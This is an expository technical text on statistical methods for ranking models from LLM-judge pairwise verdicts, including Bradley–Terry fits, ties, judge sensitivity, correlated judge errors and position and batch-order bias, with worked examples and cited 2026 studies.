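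Regularisation makes the scores finite whatever the results. One version subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Another adds imaginary results to the table. Suppose A has beaten B in all ten comparisons. If we add half an imaginary win to each side, the odds are 10.5 to 0.5 and the gap is 3.04, or about 530 points on the usual leaderboard scale. If we add a whole win to each, the odds are 11 to 1 and the gap is 2.40, or about 420 points. The verdicts show that A is better, but the size of the estimated gap depends largely on the regularisation.

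### Ties

The simplest treatment of a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the tie a third outcome instead. The probabilities that A wins, that the judge declares a tie, and that B wins are in the ratio

$$e^{u_A} \;:\; \nu\, e^{(u_A+u_B)/2} \;:\; e^{u_B},$$

where $\nu$ measures how readily the judge declares ties. Among the verdicts that name a winner, the Bradley–Terry equation still holds. Ties are most likely when the scores are close, so a pair with unusually many ties pulls its two scores together.

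Counting ties as half-wins and fitting Davidson's model can give quite different score gaps. If A wins 50 comparisons, B wins 20 and 30 are ties, half-wins turn the result into 65 to 35, a gap of 0.62. Davidson's model bases the gap on the 50 to 20 split, which gives 0.92, with $\nu=0.95$. When the judge ties about equally often on every pair, counting half-wins mostly shrinks the scale and rarely changes the ranking. The choice of method matters more when converting scores back into win rates, because a gap of 0.62 predicts A's share of wins plus half the ties, not A's share of decisive verdicts.

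The right method depends on how the ties arose. If a tie stands for two contradictory verdicts, as in Zheng and colleagues' protocol, each response won once, so counting the tie as half a win for each recovers the order-averaged win rate exactly. Under Davidson's model, the tie would count as a verdict that the responses are equally good, which the judge never gave.

### Soft verdicts

Before a judge writes "first" or "second", it assigns a probability to each, and a fit can use that probability in place of the verdict. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call this soft Bradley–Terry. If $q_{ij}$ is the judge's probability that $i$ is better, each comparison contributes

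$$q_{ij}\ln p_{ij}+(1-q_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})$$

to the log-likelihood. The fitting condition stays the same, except that the sum of an item's probabilities replaces its number of wins. Qian and colleagues first average over display order. If the judge gives A a 90% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the soft verdict is 65%. The corresponding hard verdict is just "A", the same as it would be at 99%.

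A soft verdict contains more information than a hard one, but this helps only if the judge's probabilities are consistent with each other. Qian and colleagues tested this with eight small open-weight models as judges on SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each and human ratings on four aspects such as coherence. For six of the eight judges, hard verdicts gave rankings closer to the human ones than soft verdicts did, averaged over the aspects. When they pooled all eight judges, soft verdicts did better, with a rank correlation of 0.494 against 0.473, probably because pooling averages out some of the inconsistencies.

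Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. A researcher can ask such a judge to state a percentage and use that in the same formula, but the stated percentage may differ from how often the judge would choose A.

The usual formulas for uncertainty also fail for soft verdicts, because they apply only when a rate of, say, 65% comes from random wins and losses. A token probability of 65% barely changes when we repeat the query, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts.

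### Many verdicts on one prompt

If verdicts are independent, comparing a pair $n$ times adds $n\,p(1-p)$ to the precision of its score gap. In the table of 45 verdicts, the direct comparisons of A and B contribute 15 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 3.33, and the indirect route through C adds 1.40. The standard error of the gap is $1/\sqrt{4.73}=0.46$. The estimated gap is 0.69, so a 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.59. Because this interval includes zero, we can't say with confidence that A is better than B.

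When the contestants are models, the weakest assumption in this calculation is that verdicts are independent. If a judge reruns a comparison on one prompt, it sees the same two responses and will probably give the same verdict. Even without reruns, A's response to a prompt may be compared with both B's and C's, and if it happens to be unusually good, it will tend to win both comparisons.

Suppose a judge compares two models on 500 prompts, ten times each, and the first model wins 60% overall. Two verdicts on different prompts disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In Ayyagari's experiments, two runs on the same comparison disagreed at most 9.7% of the time. Taking that rate, the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt is 1 − 0.097/0.48, or about 0.8. With $m$ verdicts per prompt and correlation $r$, the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative is

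$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}=\frac{5000}{1+9\times 0.8}\approx 610.$$

An interval that treats all 5,000 verdicts as independent is almost three times too narrow. The 9.7% disagreement rate was the highest, so the ten runs would add even less for steadier judges.

The remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit of data. In a cluster bootstrap, we draw 500 prompts with replacement, keep all the verdicts on each drawn prompt together (all pairs, reruns and display orders), refit the scores, and repeat perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of each score's refitted values is its 95% interval. More quickly, we can fit the model once, add up the differences between actual and expected wins within each prompt, and estimate the variance of the scores from how much those sums vary across prompts. When human visitors vote on their own prompts, the visitor may be the better cluster, since one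 person can cast many votes with the same tastes.

### How Arena computes its scores

Arena's open-source code includes the basic Bradley–Terry model and an extended version that adds features of the comparison. LMArena uses the extended version for its style-controlled leaderboard. According to Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the company releases a fraction of its votes and has logged every change of method since July 2025.

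Each score comes with a confidence interval. The leaderboard also shows two kinds of rank, according to Arena. The raw rank orders the models by score and never contains ties. The rank spread shows the best and worst rank a model could have, given the confidence intervals of all the models.

LMArena's sample ranking shows how wide such a spread can be. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 1055.3 to 1067.2 points. Six of the models listed above it, from OpenAI's o3 down to a version of Llama 4 Maverick, score between 1067 and 1079. Of those six, only o3 and ChatGPT-4o have intervals entirely above Gemini 2.5 Flash's. DeepSeek-R1's interval starts at 1067.19, so it overlaps Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.03 points.

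Calling a lead clear only when the two models' intervals don't overlap is cautious. DeepSeek-R1 leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13 points. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.8 points, and the lead would be clear in a test of this pair alone. The caution is reasonable because a leaderboard with hundreds of models allows thousands of such comparisons, and some leads would look clear by chance.

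### A sensitivity for each judge

With several judges, the obvious approach is to pool all their verdicts and fit one set of scores. Qian and colleagues show that if every judge compares the same pairs, pooling soft verdicts is the same as averaging the judges' probabilities first. A judge whose probabilities are all near 50% then gets the same weight as one that separates good responses from bad.

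Their alternative, BT-σ, gives each judge $k$ its own spread $\sigma_k$:

$$\ln\frac{p^{(k)}_{AB}}{1-p^{(k)}_{AB}}=\frac{u_A-u_B}{\sigma_k}.$$

Judge $k$'s sensitivity is $1/\sigma_k$. For a score gap of 1, a judge with $\sigma_k=0.5$ prefers the better response 88% of the time, and one with $\sigma_k=2$ prefers it 62% of the time. The fit estimates the scores and sensitivities together, without human labels, and each judge influences the scores in proportion to its sensitivity. Doubling all the scores and all the $\sigma_k$ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the fit can determine only the ratios between judges' sensitivities and can't estimate the sensitivity of a single judge on its own.

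On SummEval, BT-σ raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.494 to 0.505. On Topical-Chat, a set of 60 dialogues with six candidate replies each, it raised the correlation from 0.585 to 0.598. These gains are small, but BT-σ also did slightly better than a version that used the human ratings to calibrate each judge. Gemma-2-9B on its own, with ordinary soft Bradley–Terry, reached 0.504 on SummEval, practically the same as the whole panel of eight, but the panel has the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which judge is best.

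The estimated sensitivities mostly reflect how consistent a judge is. Across the eight judges on SummEval, they correlated at 0.90 with the share of response triples on which the judge avoided cycles, and at 0.72 with agreement with humans. A judge can also get a low sensitivity because averaging over display order turns a strong position effect into probabilities near 50%.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) starts from ratings instead of comparisons. Each response has a latent quality, and each judge has a sensitivity and a set of thresholds, so a 4 from a lenient judge can indicate lower quality than a 4 from a strict one. The pairwise version replaces the ratings with a Bradley–Terry likelihood that has a sensitivity for each judge and an optional parameter for ties. *AGORA* decides whether to include the tie parameter and whether to penalise extreme sensitivities by checking which version better predicts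 a held-out 20% of the verdicts.

Ahn tested pairwise AGORA on SummEval, Topical-Chat and WMT22, which has 19,725 translated segments, using 100 random panels of five judges drawn from ten models. Pairwise AGORA matched or beat the basic sensitivity model in every test, but its gains were only 0.001 to 0.014 in rank correlation. On the full WMT22 data, the basic sensitivity model did worse than plain Bradley–Terry (0.349 against 0.359), so estimating sensitivities doesn't always help. Averaging the original ratings on the same data gave 0.434, higher than the 0.363 that pairwise AGORA reached after converting them into comparisons.

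In Ahn's test, the judges rated responses individually instead of comparing them, and Ahn derived each verdict by picking the higher-rated response. As in UltraFeedback, one judge's verdicts therefore can't form a cycle. They also have no position effects, so the test provides little evidence about how the method handles cycles or position effects.

### Judges who want different things

A sensitivity parameter can reduce a judge's weight, but it can't represent a judge who ranks the responses in a different order. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer A 15% of the time. Pooled, A wins 31%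 of comparisons with B, and collecting more verdicts only makes that figure more precise. All three judges have the same sensitivity, so reweighting them by sensitivity doesn't change the result.

Yu and colleagues add a second term to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p^{(k)}_{AB}}{1-p^{(k)}_{AB}}=\gamma_k(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\sum_{\ell}U_{k\ell}\,(V_{A\ell}-V_{B\ell}).$$

Here $\mu$ holds the consensus scores, and $\gamma_k$ is now the sensitivity of judge $k$ to that consensus. Each $V_\ell$ is another quality on which responses differ, such as correctness rather than polish, and $U_{k\ell}$ measures how much judge $k$ favours it compared with the average judge. Many combinations of these terms give the same choice rates. To make the split unique, the model defines the consensus as the average of the judges' scores and requires the $V_\ell$ to be uncorrelated with it.

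In the coding example, the consensus still ranks the buggy answer first because two of the three judges do. The extra term adds a separate ranking for the expert, so a user can see the disagreement and decide whose opinion should count.

The extra term made more difference than sensitivity on real data. Yu and colleagues compared how well three models predicted verdicts left out of the fit: pooled Bradley–Terry, a sensitivity-only model called judge-aware ranking, and their own.

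| Data | Pooled | Sensitivity only | With disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| In-house set | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Judges' sensitivities hardly helped predict individual verdicts. Judges in the three public data sets evidently differ in what they prefer, not just in how sharply they prefer it.

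The model offers much less protection against a biased judge that supplies many of the verdicts. Yu and colleagues added a source that always favoured a fixed group of candidates and contributed about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. On UltraFeedback, the model's new ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the original, while the two simpler models came close to −0.27. On Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, the model's correlations were only 0.17 and 0.23, which were higher than those of the simpler models but meant the ranking was barely preserved. On the in-house data, all three models had correlations of about −0.33.

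### Why a panel is worth fewer judges than it has

All these models assume that the judges make independent errors, given the scores and each judge's parameters. Language models share training data, and some learn from each other's outputs, so they may well make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 78%, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. Suppose instead that 20% of comparisons mislead every judge, and that each judge is right on 87.5% of the rest. Each judge is still right on 70% overall, but the majority of three is right on only 77%, and no panel of any size can get above 80%.

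The formula from the section on prompts also applies to averaged scores from several judges. If the errors of $K$ judges all have correlation $r$, their average is as precise as the average of $K/(1+(K-1)r)$ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent judges and seventeen to 1.9, and adding more never brings the number to two.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove a stronger result for yes-or-no judgments. They construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, yet a method that knows each judge's accuracy but assumes independence keeps making errors however many judges we add. Sometimes most judges agree on the wrong answer, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A method that models the dependence between judges'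 errors can recognise this pattern, and its error rate falls to zero as we add judges. This requires the dependence to vary with which answer is correct, in a way that the method can learn.

There is good evidence that real models share errors. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families on questions with known answers. Two models will often fail together simply because a question is hard, so the study estimated each model's chance of failing at each level of difficulty. It found significantly more joint failures than those chances predict. In pairs that shared more failures, one model acting as judge also tended to endorse the other's answers too readily, with a correlation of about 0.51 on one benchmark and 0.45 on another. Giving less weight to judges that shared failures with the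 rest of the panel or with the model under test improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote. The weights also reflected each judge's measured competence, which may explain some of that gain.

Large panels make many mistakes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a set of exam questions with definite answers. On Chatbot Arena data, the majority disagreed with the human label 34% of the time, though some of that disagreement may come from errors in the human votes. Ba and colleagues then scored each item for risk, using the judges' probabilities and how the judges responded to changes such as a swapped display order. On the half of MMLU items with the lowest risk, the majority was wrong 6% of the time, so such a score can help decide which verdicts a person should check.

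Ahn tested AGORA on panels in which two of the five judges came from the same model family, and it beat simple averaging in 96% of them. This supports choosing AGORA over averaging, but errors that judges share also affect an average, so the comparison can't measure how much damage those errors do.

If we cluster by prompt, keeping all the judges' verdicts on a prompt together when we resample, the intervals widen to reflect errors that the whole panel makes on some prompts but not others. But if every judge favours longer answers on every prompt, that bias is the same in each resample, so the interval will be narrow and centred on the wrong value. Detecting the bias requires information from outside the panel, such as human labels.

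## Verdicts that depend on the order of presentation

Unlike an error shared by a whole panel, a judge's preference for one display slot can be detected without human labels, by swapping the two responses and asking again. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports such a test with four judges, each of which compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. The share of pairs on which a judge picked the same slot both times, and so contradicted itself, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

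Some of these contradictions are due to chance. A judge that tosses a fair coin for every verdict favors neither slot, but it still picks the same slot twice on half of the pairs. To measure a position effect, we need to know how often the judge picked the first slot twice and how often it picked the second slot twice.

### Adding position to the model

The position effect $b$, earlier called the slot term, comes from Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model. We add $b$ to A's log-odds when A comes first and subtract it when A comes second. A judge with a negative $b$ prefers the second slot. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for LLM judges and gives each judge its own scores and its own $b$.

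If we know A's win rate in each order, we can compute the score gap as the average of the two log-odds and the position effect $b$ as half their difference. In the earlier example, the judge chooses A 90% of the time when A is first and 40% when A is second, so the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. The score gap is therefore 0.90 and $b$ is 1.30. Without a position effect, this judge would choose A 71% of the time.

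We can also estimate $b$ from just one verdict per order on each of many pairs. Write $x$ for the score gap and $L$ for the logistic function, so that $L(y)/L(-y)=e^y$. The chance that the first slot wins twice, divided by the chance that the second slot wins twice, is

$$\frac{L(x+b)\,L(-x+b)}{L(-x-b)\,L(x-b)}=e^{x+b}\,e^{-x+b}=e^{2b}.$$

If the first slot won twice on 80 pairs and the second slot won twice on 20, then $e^{2b}=4$ and $b=0.69$, regardless of the gap between the responses in each pair. The estimate requires only that $b$ is the same for every pair and that the verdicts are independent, so Bradley–Terry scores don't have to fit the judge.

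*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method that allows several verdicts per order. Pairs on which the same response always wins don't help estimate $b$, so only 2,635 of the 4,201 groups of swapped verdicts were informative. If a judge always picks the first slot, the estimate is infinite, so *OSCAR* adds a penalty to keep it finite.

### When the data can determine the position effect

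Judging pairs in both orders isn't strictly necessary to identify the position effect. Cai and colleagues prove that, if a chain of comparisons links all the responses, the effect is identified exactly when some cycle of comparisons has a nonzero order sum. The order sum is the number of steps around the cycle that go from the response in the first slot to the one in the second, minus the number that go the other way. A pair judged in both orders is the shortest possible cycle, and its sum is 2 because we go from A to B using the comparison with A first and return using the one with B first.

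A longer cycle can identify the position effect even if each pair appears in only one order. For the earlier judge, a position effect of 1.5 produced a cycle among A, B and C when they always appeared in alphabetical order. The order sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the position effect is identified. The log-odds for the response in the first slot are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and −0.5 for A over C. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 1.5, the correct value of $b$.

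But the model would give the same estimates for a judge that had no position effect and really did prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It fits both judges perfectly because it has three unknowns (two score gaps and $b$) and only three rates to fit. Verdicts with the order swapped would distinguish the two judges, because only the one with the position effect would change its choices.

Under some designs, we can't identify the position effect. Suppose a developer always puts new models first and old models second. Every cycle then alternates between new and old, and its order sum is zero. Adding $b$ to every new model's score would fit the verdicts as well as a position effect of $b$, so we can't separate a preference for new models from a preference for the first slot, however much data we collect. The same problem arises if every model is compared with one baseline that always occupies the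 same slot. The ranking of the other models is unaffected, because the error shifts all their scores equally, but we can't tell how they compare with the baseline.

### What order-averaging leaves behind

Many researchers avoid the position term by averaging the verdicts from the two orders. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the position effect is 2.

| Pair | True gap | Better response wins when first | Better response wins when second | Average | Log-odds of the average |
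|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |
| A–C | 2 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 1.05 |

Averaging over the two presentation orders removes the preference for a slot, in that two equally good responses each win half the time. It also ranks the responses correctly, because the averaged win rate always rises with the score gap, as Cai and colleagues show.

However, the log-odds are no longer additive. The product rule predicts 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 for A against C, but the averaged rate gives 1.05. No Bradley–Terry scores fit these averages, even though each response has a single score and the position effect is constant. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any scores when a judge with a position effect compares three responses with one another. A judge with consistent preferences can therefore fail a product-rule test on order-averaged verdicts.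 Strong stochastic transitivity is a safer test because averaging preserves it.

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.50 apart and predict rates of 62% and 73%, each about one percentage point off. Detecting this misfit reliably would take roughly 3,000 verdicts per pair. The error in the scale is much larger, because the fitted gaps are only half the true ones.

The distortion arises because we averaged probabilities rather than log-odds. For neighbouring responses, the log-odds in the two orders are 3 and −1, which average to the true gap of 1. When a judge supplies probabilities, we could average their log-odds, whereas Qian and colleagues average the probabilities before fitting. But a probability very close to 0% or 100% can dominate an average of log-odds. When a judge only picks a winner, we can't average log-odds for a single pair, because one win out of one has infinite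 log-odds, so we have to fit the model with a position term instead.

### Why a biased judge looks insensitive

If a judge has sensitivity $\gamma$, its log-odds are $\gamma x+b$ or $\gamma x-b$, depending on the order. Its order-averaged choice rate is

$$m(x)=\tfrac12\big[L(\gamma x+b)+L(\gamma x-b)\big].$$

The logistic function has slope $L(b)(1-L(b))$ at both $b$ and $-b$. Near equal quality, the averaged rate therefore rises by $\gamma L(b)(1-L(b))$ per unit of score gap. Log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities around 50%, so the judge's apparent sensitivity is $4\gamma L(b)(1-L(b))$.

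Now let $D$ be the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second when the responses are equally good. Then $L(b)=(1+D)/2$, and

$$\gamma_{\text{apparent}}=4\gamma\cdot\frac{1+D}{2}\cdot\frac{1-D}{2}=\gamma\,(1-D^2).$$

This is the main theoretical result of Liu and colleagues. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and its apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true value. If it picks the first one 60% of the time, $D$ is 0.2 and the figure is 96%, so only strong position effects reduce apparent sensitivity much. The reduction is smaller when the gap between the responses is larger. In the example with a position effect of 2, the formula gives 42%, while the actual figures are 45% for a gap of 1 and 53% for a gap of 2.

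With a single judge, this mostly changes the scale of the scores. With a panel, it also changes how much each judge influences the ranking, because models such as BT-σ give more weight to more sensitive judges. A judge that is good at telling responses apart but favours one slot will get too little weight, and a researcher who screens judges by sensitivity may drop it.

Unbalanced orders can make the error worse. Liu and colleagues calculate an example with a true sensitivity of 1, a position effect of 1 and score gaps between 0 and 1. With balanced orders, the formula gives an apparent sensitivity of about 0.79. If the better response comes first in only 40% of comparisons, the fitted sensitivity falls to 0.53. If it came first in more than half, the position effect would raise the estimate instead.

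### Position effects in real judges

Liu and colleagues tested their result on 65,208 verdicts from the four data sets that Yu and colleagues had used to compare their model with simpler ones. The in-house set has 18 judges and 45 models. One judge, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, chose the first response in over 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. In a fit without a position term, it ranked 17th out of 18 for sensitivity. Among the other judges, Llama-4-Scout preferred the second response, with an estimated $D$ of −0.71, and GPT-OSS-120b had little preference for either position, with an estimated $D$ of 0.18.

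To test the formula, they estimated model scores and position effects on 594 questions. They then estimated each judge's sensitivity on 198 other questions, once with the position effect and once without. Including the position effect raised the estimate for 14 of the 15 judges with usable results. Llama-4-Scout's rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The ratio of the two estimates followed $1-D^2$ closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between their logarithms.

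This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the score gaps are small and neither slot gets better responses on average, the ratio of the two fitted sensitivities will be close to $1-D^2$ whatever verdicts the judge gives. Both fits reproduce the same observed link between score gaps and verdicts, and they differ only in the steepness of the logistic curve at the point where each is evaluated. The match confirms that the formula works for gaps of realistic size, but not that the position effect is constant or that the corrected sensitivity is the true one.

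The correction also didn't work for every biased judge. For the DeepSeek model and Mixtral-8x7B, the estimated sensitivity was zero after including position. A judge that almost always picks the response shown first leaves very few verdicts that could show whether it can tell good responses from bad.

Predictions of new verdicts provide better evidence that position matters. Liu and colleagues measured log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the verdict that occurred. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns 50% scores 0.69.

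| Data | Judges | Log loss without position | Log loss with position | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 18 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 20 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 14% |

The full OSCAR model also has terms for response length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. Adding these terms lowered the log loss by at most another 0.007.

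These gains in predicting verdicts may come only from modelling which slot each judge favours, so they needn't improve the ranking. On MT-Bench, the ranking improved slightly. Adding the position term moved GPT-4 from second to first, ahead of claude-v1, and the order of all six models then matched a ranking based on 1,689 human votes. The new scores also predicted those votes better, but reduced log loss by only about 1.5%. The position term had a larger effect on the choice of judges. On three of the four data sets, it changed which judges were the three least sensitive. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th out of 20.

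Order-averaging would have been good enough for most of these judges. On the in-house data, the median judge kept 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity after averaging, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54% and the small Gemma-3n model 71%.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, showing every pair of responses in both orders. The estimated position effects varied widely in size and direction. They then took the five judges that contradicted themselves most often, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and discarded 95% of the swapped verdicts so that one order dominated. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, and worse still when they added eight artificial judges that picked the first slot 90% of the time regardless of the responses. Fits with a position effect for each judge remained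 stable in both tests.

A position term recovers what the judge prefers, which may not be what people prefer. DIAL's second stage therefore combines the judges' corrected scores into a consensus and calibrates it with a small number of human comparisons. One version only rescales the consensus, while another also lets the human comparisons change it. With all 21 judges, both versions produced rankings close to the human one from so few human labels that a fit to those labels alone often had no finite solution. But on Chatbot Arena's non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the assumption that human scores are a rescaled version of the overall consensus. Refitting the consensus on those prompts alone largely removed the mismatch.

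### Choosing a remedy

The next table shows what each remedy would report, given unlimited verdicts, for the judge with a position effect of 2.

| Method | Estimated gap when the true gap is 1 | Estimated gap when the true gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Both orders, contradictions count as ties (half-wins) | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Both orders, contradictions discarded | 2 | 4 |
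| Position term in the model | 1 | 2 |

Random order requires only one verdict per pair. It gives the same rates as averaging both orders, but with more noise. For repeated verdicts on a pair with a gap of 1, using each order exactly half the time takes about half as many verdicts as random order for the same precision. The orders have to be balanced for each pair and each judge. If each model only appears equally often in each slot overall, it could still come first against its weak opponents and second against its strong ones.

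Averaging both orders is common outside AI evaluation too. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had language models compare texts such as campaign adverts and say which was more negative. They presented the texts in different orders, averaged the probabilities of the possible answers, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores. The attenuation does little harm if a researcher uses such scores only to rank texts, but it matters more if they interpret the distances between scores.

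Discarding contradictions has a surprising result. The chance that A wins in both orders, divided by the chance that B does, is

$$\frac{L(x+b)\,L(x-b)}{L(-x-b)\,L(-x+b)}=e^{2x}.$$

The position effect cancels, so the remaining verdicts fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, except that every gap is twice its true size. Halving the scores would correct this. However, discarding the pairs on which the judge contradicts itself loses a lot of data. In the example, these are 71% of pairs when the gap is 1 and half when the gap is 2.

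The formula also assumes that the two verdicts are independent random draws. If a judge always gives the same verdict when shown the same pair in the same order, it prefers the same answer after a swap only when the score gap is larger than the position effect. Discarding contradictions then removes every close pair. Real judges are close to deterministic, so the doubled gaps are better treated as a property of the model than as a correction for real data.

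If a judge can declare ties, it may name a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other, and a researcher has to decide whether that counts as a contradiction. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts these cases separately from full reversals. It also separates pairs with the same winner in both orders from pairs with two ties. Without that distinction, a judge could seem more consistent simply because it declares more ties.

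*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a Bradley–Terry model with a position term instead of average win rates, and its analysis allows the position effect to differ between judges. Of the methods in the table, only this one recovers the correct scale. It can also handle unbalanced orders, as long as the position effect is identified. But it needs a record of which response was in which slot. If a data set always lists the winner first, without recording the original order, nobody can estimate the position effect from it.

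The safest approach is to collect both orders and also fit the position term, because balanced orders limit the error if the term is slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues show that, for small position effects, the error from leaving position out is proportional to $b^2$ when the orders are balanced and can be proportional to $b$ when they aren't. If the model captures all but a tenth of the effect, the remaining error is about a hundredth of what it would be without the term in a balanced design, and about a tenth in an unbalanced one.

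### When the position effect isn't constant

All these calculations assume that a judge has the same position effect on every comparison. Cai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that order sensitivity varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

If the position effect varies between pairs but is equally strong in both orders of a given pair, it can't produce a cycle, because averaging the two orders still gives the right winner for each pair. It can, however, make a weaker opponent look stronger. Suppose A is 1 point above B, with no position effect for that pair, and 2 points above C, with a position effect of 4 points. After averaging, A beats B 73% of the time but beats C only 56% of the time. If B beats C 73% of the time, these rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though each response has a single fixed score.

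Variation between prompts can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A is better by 2 points on coding prompts, where the judge has a position effect of 4, and model B is better by 1 point on writing prompts, where the judge has none. Averaged over both orders, A wins 56% of the coding comparisons and 27% of the writing comparisons. If half the prompts are of each kind, B wins 59% overall. Without any position effect, A would win 88% of the coding comparisons and 57% overall. Showing every pair in both orders doesn't prevent this reversal, because the position effect still lowers A's win rate on coding prompts and doesn't change B's on writing prompts.

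Some responses may also benefit more than others from coming first, for instance because they have a striking opening. Let the first slot add $a_A$ to A's log-odds and $a_B$ to B's. The average of A's log-odds over the two orders is then $u_A-u_B+(a_A-a_B)/2$. Verdicts alone can't separate a better response from one that gains more from the first slot, since each response's benefit becomes part of its estimated score.

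Cai and colleagues simulated a position effect that varied randomly between pairs, while their model assumed a constant one for each judge. When the standard deviation of the effect rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation with the true human scores fell from 0.98 to 0.93, which was still better than ignoring position. The simulated variation was unrelated to the quality of the responses, though, unlike in the example with coding and writing. With swapped verdicts, a researcher can check for this problem by estimating $b$ separately for each type of prompt.

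### Order effects within a batch

Some judges rate a whole list of items in a single prompt, which saves tokens but lets earlier ratings influence later ones. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. The judges accepted or rejected each proposal in turn. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The other two judges showed the same tendency.

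Li and Ding model the log-odds of acceptance as

$$\theta_{\text{item}}+\beta\cdot[\text{previous item accepted}]+f\cdot[\text{first in the batch}]+g_{\text{batch}},$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the item, $\beta$ is negative for all three judges, and $g$ allows a judge to be stricter in some batches than in others. For GPT and Claude, they extend the model to the previous three ratings. Position matters a great deal in the version fitted to Claude. In a batch of six equally good items, it predicts that Claude accepts the first 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the others 51% to 54%. Li and Ding then collected 100 new batches from each judge. The models' 95% prediction ranges contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies of one rating following another, one to three places apart.

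Shuffling the items and averaging their ratings is usually good enough for finding the best one. Li and Ding prove that this method picks the best item, given enough batches, if that item is far enough ahead of the rest. The more careful Williams square puts every item in each position equally often and has every item immediately follow every other item equally often. In simulations with six items, it raised the chance of picking the best item by one to three percentage points for a judge like Claude. It made no detectable difference for a judge like Gemini, whose acceptance rate barely depends on position.

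Shuffling and averaging can fail when the aim is to compare two groups of items. Suppose one group has two items with log-odds of acceptance of 0 and 4, and the other has two items at 2. The average log-odds are equal, but the average acceptance rates are 74% and 88%. More batches only make us more confident in the difference. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but unequal spread. A test on the average ratings at the 5% level gave false positives in 18% of simulations with 30 batches and in 55% with 150. The false positive rate of a standard test based on their model stayed close to 5%.

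Li and Ding also tried this on a real comparison of two statistical methods that identify related terms in research papers. An earlier human evaluation had found one method's results more meaningful. The three judges rated the 30 term pairs that only one of the methods had found. GPT's average ratings agreed with the human evaluation, Claude's showed no significant difference, and Gemini's significantly favoured the other method. When Li and Ding fitted their model instead of averaging the ratings, GPT and Claude both agreed with the human evaluation, and Gemini's result was inconclusive.

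Whether the average ratings are wrong depends partly on what we want to know. The example with log-odds of 0, 4 and 2 involves no order effects, and the two groups are equal only because we defined quality as average log-odds. If we want to know how many items the judge would accept, the average rating is the right measure. Average log-odds also depend heavily on items that the judge always accepts or always rejects. The ratings put no upper limit on how extreme such an item's log-odds are, so the estimate depends on the prior that Li and Ding use to keep it finite. Gemini's verdicts were unanimous on 60% of the term pairs, so its result is especially sensitive to the choice of prior.

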